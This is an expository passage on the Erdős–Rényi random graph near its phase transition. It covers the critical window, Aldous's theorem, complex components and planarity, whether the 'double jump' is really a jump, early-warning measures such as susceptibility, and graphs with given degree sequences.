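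Bollobás stated his results in terms of edges. If the graph has n/2 + s edges, ε is 2s/n, and the dominant component has about 4s vertices. It therefore gains about four vertices, on average, for each edge added to the graph, although most edges add none. A new edge has an end in the dominant component with a probability of about 4ε, since it has two ends and the component contains a fraction 2ε of the vertices. The vertex at the other end lies in a component with an average size of about 1/ε, because that component grows like a family tree in which each member has an average of 1 − ε children. Multiplying the probability by the average size gives an expected gain of about 4 vertices, because ε cancels.

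This is a limiting rate for small ε. In a graph with an average degree of 1.05, a new edge has a 17 per cent probability of linking the dominant component to another one. When it does, it brings in 20.6 vertices on average, so the dominant component gains an average of 3.5 vertices per added edge.

### Where exactly is the critical point?

In a finite graph, any average degree within the window could reasonably be called critical. The two obvious choices for the critical edge probability are 1/n and 1/(n − 1), the second of which makes the average degree exactly one. With a million vertices they differ by about 10^(−12), while the window's width is of order 10^(−8), so it makes no practical difference which one is used.

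For other networks, a natural guess at the critical probability can fall outside the window. In the m-dimensional hypercube, the vertices are the strings of m zeros and ones, and edges join strings that differ in one place. Suppose we keep each edge with probability p. An edge leads to a vertex with m − 1 other possible edges, which suggests a critical value of 1/(m − 1). But Janson and Warnke (2016), in *On the critical probability in percolation*, cite results that put the critical value about 3.5/m³ higher. The window's width is only of order 2^(−m/3)/m, so the guess lies outside it for large m.

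Researchers studying the hypercube defined the critical probability as the value of p at which the component of a given vertex has average size n^(1/3), where n is the number of vertices. This definition works well for the hypercube, but it assumes the exponent 1/3 and would fail for networks with a different exponent. Nachmias and Peres avoided assuming an exponent by proposing the value of p at which the average component size grows fastest relative to its current size.

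Janson and Warnke proved that in G(n,p) the growth rate is largest inside the critical window, and that the inverse of this maximum rate has the same order as the window's width, n^(−4/3) in terms of p. This definition therefore recovers the exponent without assuming it. It also works for a ring of n vertices, where the earlier definition gives the wrong answer.

Janson and Warnke proved that the maximum relative growth rate of the average component size is at neither 1/n nor 1/(n − 1), the two values Peres had suggested. Well below the threshold, the average component size is about n^(1/3)/|λ|, and well above it, about 4λ²n^(1/3). At the same distance from λ = 0, the relative growth is therefore about twice as fast above as below, which gives some reason to expect the maximum on the upper side. Their numerical calculations put it near λ = 1, although they have not proved that there is only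 one maximum. For a million vertices, this would place the critical point at an average degree of about 1.01, or 505,000 edges.

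## What happens inside the critical window?

Inside the window, the average degree is 1 + λn^(−1/3), and several components of order n^(2/3) exist side by side. Spencer treats λ as time and follows how these components merge as it increases. At time λ, the edge probability is p = 1/n + λ/n^(4/3), so when λ increases by a small Δλ, each pair of vertices without an edge gains one with probability Δλ/n^(4/3).

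### How components merge

Two components with a·n^(2/3) and b·n^(2/3) vertices have ab·n^(4/3) pairs of vertices between them, none yet joined by an edge. When λ increases by Δλ, each pair gains an edge with probability Δλ/n^(4/3), so the components merge with probability ab·Δλ, that is, at rate ab.

In a graph of a million vertices, two components of 10,000 vertices each have a = b = 1. Raising λ by 0.1 adds about 500 edges and joins the two components with probability about 0.1. In a graph of a billion vertices, the same increase in λ joins two components of a million vertices each with about the same probability.

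Probabilists call a process with this merger rule the multiplicative coalescent. Doubling a component's size doubles the rate at which it merges with any given other component, which Spencer likens to gravity. New edges also fall inside components, where they create cycles without changing the component's size. A component with a·n^(2/3) vertices has about a²n^(4/3)/2 internal pairs, so it gains internal edges at rate a²/2.

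Most vertices are in tiny components throughout the window. Measured in units of n^(2/3), the component sizes add up to n^(1/3), which grows without limit as n increases, but the sum of their squares stays finite. The growth of a large component depends on this sum of squares. A large component of size a merges with a component of size b at rate ab and gains b when it does, so per unit of λ it gains on average a times the sum of the squares of the other sizes.

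### Aldous's theorem

The merger rule describes how the component sizes change. In 1997, David Aldous found their joint distribution at any given λ. Clancy (2020), in *Hidden Gems*, explains this result using the search that follows edges outward from a vertex, repeated for one component after another until it has covered the graph.

The search can be recorded as a walk that starts at zero. For each vertex processed, the walk goes up by the number of new vertices found and down by one. In Clancy's example, the search finds three new vertices from the first vertex, two from the second, two from the fourth, one from the fifth, one from the seventh and none from the rest. The walk runs through 2, 3, 2, 3, 3, 2, 2, 1, 0 and −1. It first reaches −1 at the tenth step, so the component has ten vertices. The search then restarts from an unused vertex, and the next component is complete when the walk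 first reaches −2. The size of each component is the number of steps between one record low and the next.

Suppose the search has processed t·n^(2/3) vertices. As at an average degree of one, the shortage of new vertices has by then lowered the walk by about n^(1/3)t²/2, and chance has moved it by about n^(1/3)√t. The extra λn^(−1/3) in the average degree has added n^(1/3)λt. If one divides the height of the walk by n^(1/3) and lets n grow, it converges to the random curve

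B(t) = W(t) + λt − t²/2.

W is a Brownian motion, a continuous random path whose change over any stretch of length s is normally distributed with mean zero and variance s, independently of what happened before. The term λt raises or lowers the curve depending on the sign of λ, while the shortage term −t²/2 lowers it at an increasing rate. The sum of these two terms is a parabola, so the curve is called a Brownian motion with parabolic drift.

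In the limit, a component corresponds to a stretch over which the curve stays above its lowest earlier value. To make this exact, subtract the running minimum and set

R(t) = B(t) − min B(s), with the minimum over all s from 0 to t.

An excursion is an interval in which R is positive, with R equal to zero at both ends. Let ξ₁, ξ₂, ξ₃ and so on be the lengths of the excursions in decreasing order, and let |C₁|, |C₂|, |C₃| and so on be the numbers of vertices in the largest component, the second largest, and so on. Aldous's theorem is that for every fixed λ

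n^(−2/3) · (|C₁|, |C₂|, |C₃|, …) → (ξ₁, ξ₂, ξ₃, …).

The arrow stands for convergence in distribution. For example, the probability that the largest component has between 0.5n^(2/3) and n^(2/3) vertices tends to the probability that the longest excursion has length between 0.5 and 1.

Bhamidi, Budhiraja and Wang (2018), in *Bohman-Frieze processes at criticality and emergence of the giant component*, give a stronger form of the theorem that covers all values of λ at once. The component sizes, viewed as a process in λ, converge to a multiplicative coalescent that runs from λ = −∞ to λ = +∞. At each λ, the sizes in the coalescent have the same distribution as the excursion lengths. Probabilists call this process "eternal" because it has no starting time.

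The curve also matches the behaviour on either side of the window. If λ is large and positive, the parabola stays above zero until t = 2λ, and the random part is small by comparison. One excursion therefore has length about 2λ, which corresponds to 2λn^(2/3) vertices. This is the dominant component of 2εn vertices found just above the window. If λ is large and negative, the curve slopes downwards from the start and has only short excursions. For moderate λ, the parabola and the random part are of similar size, so the component sizes stay random.

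The same walk also accounts for cycles. The surplus of a component is its number of edges minus its number of vertices, plus one. Trees have a surplus of zero, components with a single cycle have one, and complex components have two or more. The search finds only the edges of a tree, since it never checks a vertex against others already waiting in the queue. The number of these unchecked pairs is roughly the area under the walk. A large component takes about n^(2/3) steps and the walk reaches a height of about n^(1/3), so there are on the order of n such pairs, each joined by an edge with probability close to 1/n. As Clancy explains, the surplus therefore has a Poisson distribution in the limit, with a mean equal to the area under the excursion.

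### A run on 100,000 vertices

Spencer followed a single graph of 100,000 vertices through the window and recorded its ten largest components at each whole value of λ from −4 to 4. For a graph this size, n^(2/3) is about 2,150 vertices, and λ rises by one with roughly every 1,080 edges added.

| λ | Edges (rounded) | Largest, in units of n^(2/3) | Second | Third | Vertices in the largest (rounded) |
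|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 45,700 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 300 |
| −2 | 47,800 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 520 |
| 0 | 50,000 | 0.37 | 0.36 | 0.26 | 800 |
| 1 | 51,100 | 0.82 | 0.39 | 0.28 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 52,200 | 1.16 | 0.86 | 0.49 | 2,500 |
| 3 | 53,200 | 4.21 | 0.22 | 0.13 | 9,100 |
| 4 | 54,300 | 5.88 | 0.24 | 0.12 | 12,700 |

Early in the window, the largest component is not always the same one. The largest at λ = −4 is the second largest at λ = −3, because the fifth and sixth largest have merged and overtaken it. The component that eventually takes over ranks fourth at λ = −2, with 0.13 units, and is the largest by λ = −1, after merging with the tenth largest. It stays the largest in the rest of Spencer's snapshots. In large graphs generally, the last change in which component is largest happens inside the window.

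At λ = 2 there are still two components of similar size, with 1.16 and 0.86 units. Their merger rate is 1.16 × 0.86, almost exactly 1, so even if neither grew, an edge would join them directly by λ = 3 with a probability of about 63 per cent. In the run, all five of the largest components had merged by then. Together they had 3.29 units at λ = 2, and the new component has 4.21. The other 0.92 units, about 2,000 vertices, came from components too small to appear in the top ten. The second-largest component at λ = 3, with 0.22 units, had been the sixth-largest.

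As about 1,080 edges were added, the largest component grew from 2.5 to 9.1 per cent of the graph, and the size of the second largest fell by about three quarters. Another run would give different figures. At λ = 4, for instance, the equation for the giant share predicts about 7.2 units for a graph of this size, but the largest component in this run had 5.88.

### The rumour from Karp's class

We can't tell from the component sizes whether several components can be candidates for the giant at the same time. Being complex is a natural sign of a candidate, since above the window the dominant component is the only complex one.

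In 1988, students in a class taught by the computer scientist Richard Karp simulated random graphs by adding one edge at a time. According to a rumour, none of their graphs ever contained two complex components at once. If that held for nearly all large graphs, the first component to become complex would always grow into the giant and absorb the others before any of them became complex. The theory would then be much simpler, and algorithms that track components could exploit the pattern.

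Janson, Knuth and colleagues set out to prove the rumour, but their 1993 paper, *The Birth of the Giant Component*, showed that it was false. The probability that a random graph never has more than one complex component, from its first edge to its last, tends to 5π/18, or about 0.873. (Spencer's survey gives this number as the probability that two complex components do exist together at some point, which is actually about 0.127.) Karp's students had reported the state of their graphs only at n/2 edges and a few other fixed moments. At n/2 edges, the probability of at most one complex component is 0.9957. Second complex components tend to appear a little later, and only briefly.

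The number 5π/18 comes out of a step-by-step calculation. Let the excess be the number of edges minus the number of vertices, counted over the complex components only. Suppose there is a single complex component, with excess r. The excess next rises when a new edge falls between two vertices that both belong to components with cycles. Usually at least one end lies in the complex component, which then simply becomes more complex. A second complex component arises only if both ends lie in components that have a single cycle. Janson and colleagues found that this has a limiting probability of

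5 / ((6r + 1)(6r + 5)),

which is 6.5 per cent for r = 1, 2.3 per cent for r = 2 and 1.1 per cent for r = 3. The product of the probabilities of avoiding it, taken over all r, is exactly 5π/18. About half of the total risk lies in the first step, and a complex component that survives the early steps without a rival will probably never have one.

Proving that this infinite product is the limit was the hard part. The formula for each step assumes that r stays fixed while n grows, which leaves open the possibility that a new complex component forms later, when the existing one is much more tangled. Janson and colleagues ruled this out by counting the vertices in components with a single cycle. These vertices become so scarce that the probability of any new complex component forming after time λ is at most of order λ^(−3).

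They also simulated 1,000 graphs with 20,000 vertices. Of these, 897 never had more than one complex component, a slightly higher proportion than the limiting probability of 5π/18 ≈ 0.873. They suspect that the probability falls steadily towards this limit as n grows, but did not prove it. On average, the first complex component appeared after 10,331 edges, compared with a theoretical prediction of 10,299 (λ = 0.81), and had about 1,440 vertices, or 7 per cent of the graph.

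A random graph with n/2 edges (λ = 0) has no complex component with probability √(2/3), or 0.816. This probability is 0.947 at λ = −1 and falls to 0.475 at λ = 1, 0.100 at λ = 2 and 0.003 at λ = 3. The mean excess rises from 0.3 at λ = 0 to 1.5 at λ = 1, 6.4 at λ = 2 and 19.0 at λ = 3. The probability that a graph with n/2 edges has no component whose edges outnumber its vertices by more than one is 0.9325.

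### When can the graph no longer be drawn flat?

A graph is planar if it can be drawn on paper without edges crossing. Trees and components with one cycle are always planar, so only complex components can make the graph nonplanar, and they do so inside the window.

In 1960, Erdős and Rényi considered graphs with n/2 + x√n edges, for any real number x, and asserted that the probability of such a graph being nonplanar stays above some positive value. They could not calculate this value and wrote that it "may even be 1, though this seems unlikely". They gave no proof, and Janson and colleagues point out a technical error in the surrounding section of the paper, but the remark itself was right. V. E. Stepanov later proved that the probability of nonplanarity is positive. It is also below 1, because a graph without complex components is planar and the probability of having no complex components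 tends to √(2/3). Łuczak, Pittel and Wierman proved in 1994 that the probability of planarity has a limit for every λ, always strictly between 0 and 1.

The choice of x makes no difference in the limit, because it takes of order n^(2/3) edges to change λ noticeably, and √n is much smaller. In a graph of a million vertices, √n is 1,000 edges, which changes λ by 0.2. In larger graphs, the change is smaller.

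Janson and colleagues bounded the probability of planarity at n/2 edges between 0.987 and 0.9998. Noy, Ravelomanana and Rué (2012), in *On the probability of planarity of a random graph*, found the exact limit, about 0.99780. Roughly one graph in 455 is therefore nonplanar at the threshold, compared with one in ten million at λ = −3. At λ = 5, only about one graph in two million is planar.

Noy and colleagues reduce a graph to the part that determines whether it is planar. They first remove vertices of degree one repeatedly until none is left, which takes off all the hanging trees and leaves the core. Then, in the complex components, they replace each chain of vertices of degree two with a single edge. The result is the kernel, which may contain loops and parallel edges. Neither step affects whether the graph is planar. Inside the window, with high probability, exactly three edge ends meet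 at every vertex of the kernel, so they could calculate the probability that the graph is planar by counting planar kernels of this kind.

Nonplanarity inside the window almost always comes from a small pattern in which each of three vertices is linked to each of three others. The only other basic obstacle to planarity, five vertices all linked to one another, needs four edges at each vertex, and its probability at n/2 edges shrinks at least as fast as n^(−5/3). The three-by-three pattern has an excess of 3. Janson and colleagues obtained their lower bound of 0.000229 for the probability of nonplanarity by counting only graphs in which no component has an excess above 3. The exact probability is nearly ten times as high, so in about nine out of ten nonplanar graphs some component has an excess of at least 4.

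### Long, thin components

Noy and colleagues list the sizes of a critical component's parts, taken from the work of Łuczak, Pittel and Wierman. A complex component has of order n^(2/3) vertices, its core has of order n^(1/3), and its kernel has a number that does not grow with n. For a graph of a million vertices, the first two scales are 10,000 and 100. Nearly all of the component therefore consists of trees attached to the core, and a single tree can hold a sizeable share of the component's vertices. The core's branching points are of order n^(1/3) steps apart.

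In 2012, Louigi Addario-Berry, Nicolas Broutin and Christina Goldschmidt extended Aldous's theorem from the sizes of the components to their shapes. They treated each component as a metric space (a set of points with a distance between any two), with distance measured by the number of edges on the shortest path. In Clancy's statement of their result, the components converge to a sequence of random metric spaces when all distances are divided by n^(1/3). Each limiting space is a random continuous tree with finitely many pairs of points glued together, one pair for every surplus edge. Two large critical components therefore differ in shape as well as size, however large n is.

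Clancy gives a version of this in terms of epidemics. Suppose each infected person in a population of n is infectious for one day and passes the disease to each healthy person with probability p, where p is inside the window. If the outbreak starts with on the order of n^(1/3) cases, the daily number of cases stays on that scale. The outbreak lasts on the order of n^(1/3) days and reaches on the order of n^(2/3) people. In a population of a million, these scales are 100 cases a day, 100 days and 10,000 people. The limit of the daily case numbers again involves the curve W(t) + λt − t²/2.

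Above the window, where c = 1 + ε and ε³n is large, there is a simple recipe for the dominant component. Ding, Kim and colleagues (2009), in *Anatomy of a Young Giant Component in the Random Graph*, build a random graph in three steps:

1. Draw a number Z from a normal distribution with mean (2/3)ε³n and variance ε³n, round it down, and make a random kernel with twice that many vertices, each with three edge ends.
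2. Replace every edge of the kernel with a path of random length. The lengths are independent and geometrically distributed, with a mean of 1/ε.
3. At every vertex, attach the family tree of a branching process in which each individual has a Poisson number of children with mean 1 − ε.

Ding and colleagues proved that every property this construction has with high probability also holds with high probability for the real component. The construction applies when ε is much smaller than n^(−1/4). For larger ε, the kernel also has vertices with four or more edge ends, and they give a slightly longer construction that includes these vertices.

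With a billion vertices and an average degree of 1.005, the kernel has about 167 branching points joined by 250 edges. Each edge corresponds to a path with an average length of 1/ε, or 200, so the core has about 50,000 vertices. Each core vertex is the root of a tree that also has 200 vertices on average. The giant component therefore has about ten million vertices, which agrees with the formula 2εn.

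Such a component is also very long. Ding and colleagues report that the distance between two typical branching points is about (1/ε) log(ε³n), and that the greatest distance between any two vertices is about three times that. In the example, these distances are roughly 970 and 2,900 steps. For a fixed average degree above one, the greatest distance is only of order log n, and log n is about 21 for a billion vertices. A giant component has few shortcuts when it first forms, and it gains more as further edges create new cycles.

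Because the component has few shortcuts, a random walk also takes a long time to spread over it. The mixing time is the number of steps after which the walker's position hardly depends on where it started. It is of order n inside the window and of order log² n when the average degree is fixed above one. For average degrees 1 + ε in between, Ding and colleagues give the order (1/ε³) log²(ε³n), which agrees with both regimes at the ends of the range. If ε shrinks to a constant multiple of n^(−1/3), the factor 1/ε³ is of order n and the logarithm stays bounded, so the mixing time is of order n. If ε is constant, the formula gives order log² n.

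## Is the double jump really a jump?

In Spencer's run on 100,000 vertices, the largest component grew from 0.3 to 12.7 per cent of the graph as about 8,600 edges were added. Whether this growth counts as a jump depends on what one measures. The order of the largest component's size changes abruptly at an average degree of one, but its share of the vertices rises continuously from zero. The answers to some yes-or-no questions about the component change within a very narrow range well past this threshold, while other quantities change long before the threshold.

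### The order of the largest component

Erdős and Rényi used the word "jump" for the change in the order of the largest component's size from log n to n^(2/3) to n. In this sense the jump is real, because the largest component grows by a factor of order n/log n when the average degree goes from any fixed value below one to any fixed value above one.

Intermediate sizes appear if the average degree can approach one as n grows. If it exceeds one by n^(−1/4), for example, the largest component has about 2n^(3/4) vertices, which lies between n^(2/3) and n. Other excesses give every other power of n between 2/3 and 1, and smaller powers occur just below the threshold. According to *The Average Size of Giant Components Between the Double-Jump*, Erdős and Rényi expected no such intermediate sizes. Bollobás corrected this, showing that there is no double jump in the stronger sense of skipping all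 sizes in between.

Crediting Bollobás, Kang and Petrášek write that there is "in fact no jump" but a smooth transition in three phases. They mean that the largest component passes through all the intermediate sizes when average degrees near one are examined closely enough. Writers who keep the old term are considering fixed values of the average degree c. Ding and colleagues, for example, study the stretch just past the critical window but still use fixed values of c to explain "a phenomenon known as the double jump." Kang (2022), in *Phase Transitions in Random Graphs*, lists "Double jump vs smooth phase transition" among the main topics of a lecture course. The two descriptions are compatible because, when c stays fixed as n grows, the window shrinks to the single point c = 1 and the intermediate sizes no longer appear.

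### The share of the vertices

For the giant share, it helps to solve the equation 1 − y = e^(−cy) for c, as Janson and colleagues do in slightly different notation:

c = −ln(1 − y)/y = 1 + y/2 + y²/3 + …

Each share y between 0 and 1 thus has its own average degree, which gets closer to one as y gets smaller. As edges are added, the giant component's share therefore rises from zero through every value below 1.

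| Giant share | Average degree needed | Edges, if n = 1,000,000 | Edges past the threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.005 | 502,500 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 1.054 | 526,800 | 26,800 |
| 25% | 1.151 | 575,400 | 75,400 |
| 50% | 1.386 | 693,100 | 193,100 |
| 90% | 2.558 | 1,279,200 | 779,200 |
| 99% | 4.652 | 2,325,800 | 1,825,800 |

(With a million vertices, the first row still lies inside the critical window, so it is a reliable guide only for larger graphs.)

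The slope of the curve does jump at c = 1, from 0 below the threshold to 2 just above it, where y is about 2(c − 1). *Achlioptas process phase transitions are continuous* (2011) gives the slope as 4 because it counts edges per vertex. It also describes a jump in the share itself, which would require the largest component to go from a vanishing share of the vertices to at least some fixed share δ while the number of edges added was a vanishing fraction of n. In the Erdős–Rényi process, reaching a small share δ takes about δn/4 edges beyond the threshold, which is a fixed fraction of n.

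No single edge causes a visible jump in a large graph either. Adding one can enlarge the largest component by at most the size of the second largest, which never exceeds order n^(2/3), a vanishing share of the graph as n grows.

Physicists call a transition like this continuous, or second-order, and reserve "discontinuous" or "first-order" for one in which the giant component's share of the vertices jumps. Panagiotou, Spöhel and colleagues (2011), in *Explosive Percolation in Erdős-Rényi-Like Random Graph Processes*, describe the Erdős–Rényi transition as continuous in this sense. Spencer notes that just above the threshold the share grows like the first power of c − 1, as it also does in percolation on lattices of at least 19 dimensions. Some writers still use words like "sudden" alongside the technical term. *Asymptotic properties of random monomial ideals* (2026), for example, calls the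 change "abrupt" in one sentence and continuous in the next. Both words fit if "abrupt" refers to the change in the largest component's order of size or to the corner in the curve of its share.

The corner exists only in the limit. For any finite n, the average share of vertices in the largest component of G(n,p) is a polynomial in p, so it has no corner. The bend is spread over the critical window and sharpens as n grows.

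Erdős and Rényi can hardly have meant by the double "jump" that the giant component's share of the vertices changes discontinuously, because they knew the shape of the curve. Their remark appears in the same section as their theorem on that share, and they included a plot of the share against the number of edges.

### When does the giant hold half the vertices?

The probability that some component holds at least half the vertices rises very quickly from near 0 to near 1 around c = 1.386, where the giant component's share of the vertices is one half, but nothing special happens to the growth of the giant component there.

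To see how quick, one needs to know how much the size of the giant component varies from graph to graph. Bollobás and Riordan (2010), in *Asymptotic normality of the size of the giant component via a random walk*, give a short proof of a theorem that Stepanov first found for fixed c and that Pittel and Wormald extended almost down to the critical window. In G(n,p) with p = c/n, the size of the giant component approximately follows a normal distribution with mean yn and variance

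σ² = y(1 − y)n / (1 − c(1 − y))².

At c = 1.386 and y = ½, this makes σ about 1.63√n, or 1,630 vertices in a graph of a million. Near this point, the giant's share of the vertices rises by 0.81 per unit of average degree, so increasing c by 0.002 adds about 1,630 vertices, or one standard deviation. At c = 1.382, the giant's mean size is two standard deviations below half the vertices, and the probability that it reaches half is about 2 per cent. That probability is 16 per cent at 1.384, 50 per cent at 1.386, 84 per cent at 1.388 and 98 per cent at 1.390. Over the same range, the giant's average share rises only from 49.7 to 50.3 per cent.

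The same calculation works for any other share. The slope of the giant curve is y(1 − y)/(1 − c(1 − y)), and when one divides the standard deviation by n times this slope, the awkward denominator cancels. One standard deviation then corresponds to a change in average degree of

1/√(n y(1 − y)).

For a million vertices this is 0.002 at a share of one half and 0.0033 at 10 or 90 per cent. Every fixed share has its own threshold, which becomes sharper as n grows. These sharp thresholds don't imply a jump, since a bath that fills at a steady rate also reaches each mark on its side at a definite moment.

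In Kang's version of the general definition, a threshold is sharp if, for every fixed ε above zero, the property almost certainly fails at 1 − ε times the threshold and almost certainly holds at 1 + ε times the threshold. This definition concerns only the probability that a yes-or-no property holds. A quantity that grows smoothly and varies little from graph to graph will therefore have a sharp threshold for reaching any given level, without ever jumping.

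Erdős and Rényi had already defined sharp thresholds in 1960 using two functions of n, one for the position and one for the width. The threshold for the largest component to contain at least half the vertices is at n ln 2 edges, with a width of order √n. The threshold for the whole graph to be connected is at ½ n ln n edges, with a width of order n, which is much wider relative to its position. With a million vertices, the probability that the graph is connected rises from 2 to 98 per cent between about 6.2 and 8.8 million edges. The probability that the largest component contains at least half the vertices rises by the same amount over about 4,000 edges.

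The 4,000-edge range applies to G(n,p), where the number of edges is random. At c = 1.386, this randomness accounts for about two thirds of the variance in the giant's size. If the number of edges is fixed, the range shrinks to about 2,200 edges.

The emergence of the giant component is less sharp than its growth to half the vertices. Both can be framed as yes-or-no events, but the first complex component (one with more than one cycle) appears over the critical window, whose width in average degree is of order n^(−1/3), while the giant component reaches half the vertices over a range of order n^(−1/2).

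### Other ways to measure the change

The giant share, y, is one of several natural measures of how connected a graph is. Another is the share of all pairs of vertices that have a path between them. Above the threshold, nearly all such pairs lie inside the giant component, so this share is about y². Just above the threshold, it is approximately 4(c − 1)², so its slope starts at zero and its curve lacks the corner that the giant share has at c = 1. It reaches one half at an average degree of c = 1.74.

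The number of components changes even more smoothly. Each new edge reduces it by one unless both ends already lie in the same component, which almost never happens below the threshold. Erdős and Rényi showed that a graph with n vertices and N edges therefore has about n − N components in that range. Above the threshold, both ends of a new edge fall in the giant component with probability y², where y is the giant component's share of the vertices, so the decline slows, but at first only very slightly. In a graph with a million vertices and 550,000 edges, the giant component holds about 176,000 vertices, yet the number of components is about 450,550, only 550 more than n − N.

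A fourth measure is the average size of the component containing a randomly chosen vertex. Physicists call it the susceptibility, by analogy with a magnet's response to a weak field. Janson and Luczak prove in *Susceptibility in subcritical random graphs* (2008) that below the threshold it is close to 1/(1 − c), the average total size of a family in the branching process. Above the threshold, the giant component dominates the average, which becomes about y²n.

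| Measure | Below the threshold | Just above it, with ε = c − 1 | At c = 1.1, if n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of vertices in the giant component | 0 | 2ε | 17.6% |
| Share of connected pairs | close to 0 | 4ε² | 3.1% |
| Components per vertex | 1 − c/2 | 1 − c/2 + (2/3)ε³ | 0.4506 |
| Average component size of a random vertex | 1/(1 − c) | 4ε²n | 31,000 |

The second and fourth rows contain the same information, because the probability that two random vertices lie in the same component is the average size of a random vertex's component divided by n. At c = 0.95 in a graph of a million vertices, that average is 20, ten times its value at c = 0.5, but the share of connected pairs is only 0.002 per cent. The average size rises steeply before the threshold, while the share of connected pairs stays near zero until the threshold and then rises gently.

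Whole classes of measures also show no sign of the transition. Shelah and Spencer (2018), in *Can you feel the double jump*, imagine an observer who can see a random graph only through statements in a restricted logical language. The first-order language of graphs can describe individual vertices and whether they are adjacent. It can express that the graph contains a triangle, or that a path of three edges joins every two vertices, but not that the graph is connected. For every first-order statement, the limiting probability is an infinitely differentiable function of c, and c = 1 is not a special point. For instance, the probability of having no triangle tends to e^(−c³/6), which is 0.851 at c = 0.99 and 0.842 at c = 1.01.

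First-order statements cannot detect the threshold, because their truth depends only on what lies within some fixed distance of each vertex. On both sides of the threshold these surroundings are trees, apart from a few that contain a single cycle, and their statistics change smoothly with c. Detecting the threshold requires a language that also allows statements about sets of vertices, which can express that a path of any length joins two vertices. One such statement is that some component contains two separate cycles. Its limiting probability is 0 for every c below 1 and 1 for every c above 1.

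### Warning signs before the threshold

The giant share is zero below the threshold, at both c = 0.5 and c = 0.9, so extrapolating from these values would predict that it stays zero for all larger c.

The susceptibility χ, the average size of a random vertex's component, does give a hint. A new edge joins two random vertices. If their components have a and b vertices, merging them raises the sum of the squared component sizes by (a + b)² − a² − b² = 2ab, which is about 2χ² on average. Since χ is this sum divided by n, and n/2 new edges raise the average degree c by one, χ grows at the rate χ² per unit of c. Starting from χ = 1 in the empty graph, the solution is χ = 1/(1 − c). Janson and Luczak suspect that several people had noticed this argument before, and they make it rigorous.

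The reciprocal of the susceptibility is 1 − c, a straight line that reaches zero at the threshold, so two measurements are enough to locate it. At c = 0.5 and c = 0.8, a random vertex's component has on average 2 and 5 vertices. The reciprocals are 0.5 and 0.2, and the line through these points reaches zero at c = 1. Janson and Luczak also derive how much the susceptibility varies between random graphs. In a graph of a million vertices, the standard deviation is about 0.07 at c = 0.8, so estimating the threshold from these two points would typically give an error of about half a per cent. At c = 0.95 the average is 20 with a standard deviation of 2.5, and inside the window it varies widely from graph to graph, with a typical size of order n^(1/3).

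The average component size depends on how one samples. If one picks a random component instead of a random vertex, the average is n divided by the number of components, or 1/(1 − c/2). This average is 1.67 at c = 0.8 and 2 at c = 1, and it does nothing remarkable at c = 1. Most components are single vertices or tiny trees, and they outweigh the few larger ones in this average.

The divergence of the susceptibility also does not by itself prove that a giant component emerges. Many medium-sized components could produce a high average, and Janson and Luczak note that a formal proof along these lines needs further work. Conversely, a component containing a fraction δ of the vertices makes the susceptibility at least δ²n, so no giant component can exist while the susceptibility stays bounded.

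To calculate the susceptibility directly, one has to know the size of every component. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026), in *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*, propose a method that avoids this. They choose a small fraction h of the vertices at random as "observers" and count the vertices that at least one observer can reach. The susceptibility is the rate at which this count grows as one adds observers. For G(n,p), one can work out the share S of vertices reached in the same way as the giant share. A vertex stays unreached if it is not an observer and has no edge to a reached vertex, so

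1 − S = (1 − h)e^(−cS).

In a graph of a million vertices, 1,000 observers reach about 2,000 vertices at c = 0.5, 4,900 at c = 0.8, 9,600 at c = 0.9 and 44,000 at c = 1. This steepening rise is the warning that the transition is near. Goltsev and Dorogovtsev also find it in directed networks and before some transitions in which the giant component does jump. *Susceptibility in inhomogeneous random graphs* (2009) likewise uses the susceptibility to locate the threshold in graphs where some pairs of vertices are more likely to have an edge than others.

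Chen, Schröder and colleagues (2014), in *Micro-transition cascades to percolation*, extract a forecast from the largest component while it is still tiny. As the threshold approaches, its size grows roughly like the inverse square of the remaining distance. Doubling the size therefore means shortening the distance by a factor of √2. If the component first reaches i vertices at p_i edges per vertex, and 2i vertices at p_(2i), the threshold should be near

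(√2 p_(2i) − p_i)/(√2 − 1).

For i = 128, their simulations gave a threshold of 0.499585 edges per vertex, compared with the true value of 0.5. But they had to average the positions over many simulated graphs, because the largest component in any one graph grows in irregular steps and may skip a given size altogether. Someone watching a single network could not take this average.

All of these forecasts also depend on knowing the law by which the measured quantity grows, which differs between kinds of network. *The critical percolation window in growing random graphs* (2025) shows that in those graphs the susceptibility stays finite throughout the critical window, so an observer could not detect the threshold by waiting for the susceptibility to diverge. Averages of higher powers of the component size still diverge there, so the approaching threshold can be detected, but only with measures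 that give the largest components more weight.

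## Which changes to the rules keep the transition smooth, and which make it a true jump?

Most variants of G(n,p) that mathematicians have studied change the threshold, but the giant component's share of the vertices still grows continuously from zero. In a few, the giant structure contains at least a quarter of the vertices as soon as it appears.

### Graphs with chosen degrees

Suppose one fixes the degree of every vertex in advance and picks at random among all graphs with those degrees. As before, the search can keep going when d*, the average degree at the end of a random edge, is above 2. If f_i is the share of vertices with degree i, this condition becomes

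Σ i(i − 2) f_i > 0.

Michael Molloy and Bruce Reed proved in 1995 that, under mild conditions, a giant component exists if this sum is positive and does not exist if it is negative. A vertex of degree one contributes −1 to the sum, a vertex of degree two contributes 0, and a vertex of degree ten contributes +80, so a few hubs can outweigh many poorly connected vertices. If 99 per cent of the vertices have one edge and 1 per cent have twelve, the average degree is 1.11, the sum is 0.21, and there is a giant component. If 90 per cent have one edge and 10 per cent have four, the average degree is higher, at 1.3, but the sum is −0.1 and there is no giant component.

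*The scaling window for a random graph with a given degree sequence*, by Hatami and Molloy, describes what happens near the threshold in terms of a quantity R, which has the same order as the average cubed degree. The largest component at the threshold has order n^(2/3) R^(−1/3), and the window has a width of order n^(−1/3) R^(2/3), measured in d*. If R stays bounded as n grows, these orders are the same as in G(n,p). When R is large, the largest component is smaller because the search finds the hubs early and soon runs short of them.

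In many models of real networks, the share of vertices with degree i falls like i^(−τ). If τ is above 4, R is bounded and nothing essential changes. For τ between 3 and 4, Hatami and Molloy cite van der Hofstad's result for a closely related model, in which the window has width of order n^(−(τ−3)/(τ−1)) and the largest component inside it has size of order n^((τ−2)/(τ−1)). With τ = 3.5 and a million vertices, these scales are 0.063 and about 4,000, compared with 0.01 and 10,000 in G(n,p). If τ is 3 or less, the average squared degree grows without limit. The sum is then positive in any large graph, even after one deletes most of the edges at random, so in that sense there is no threshold.

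### Networks that grow

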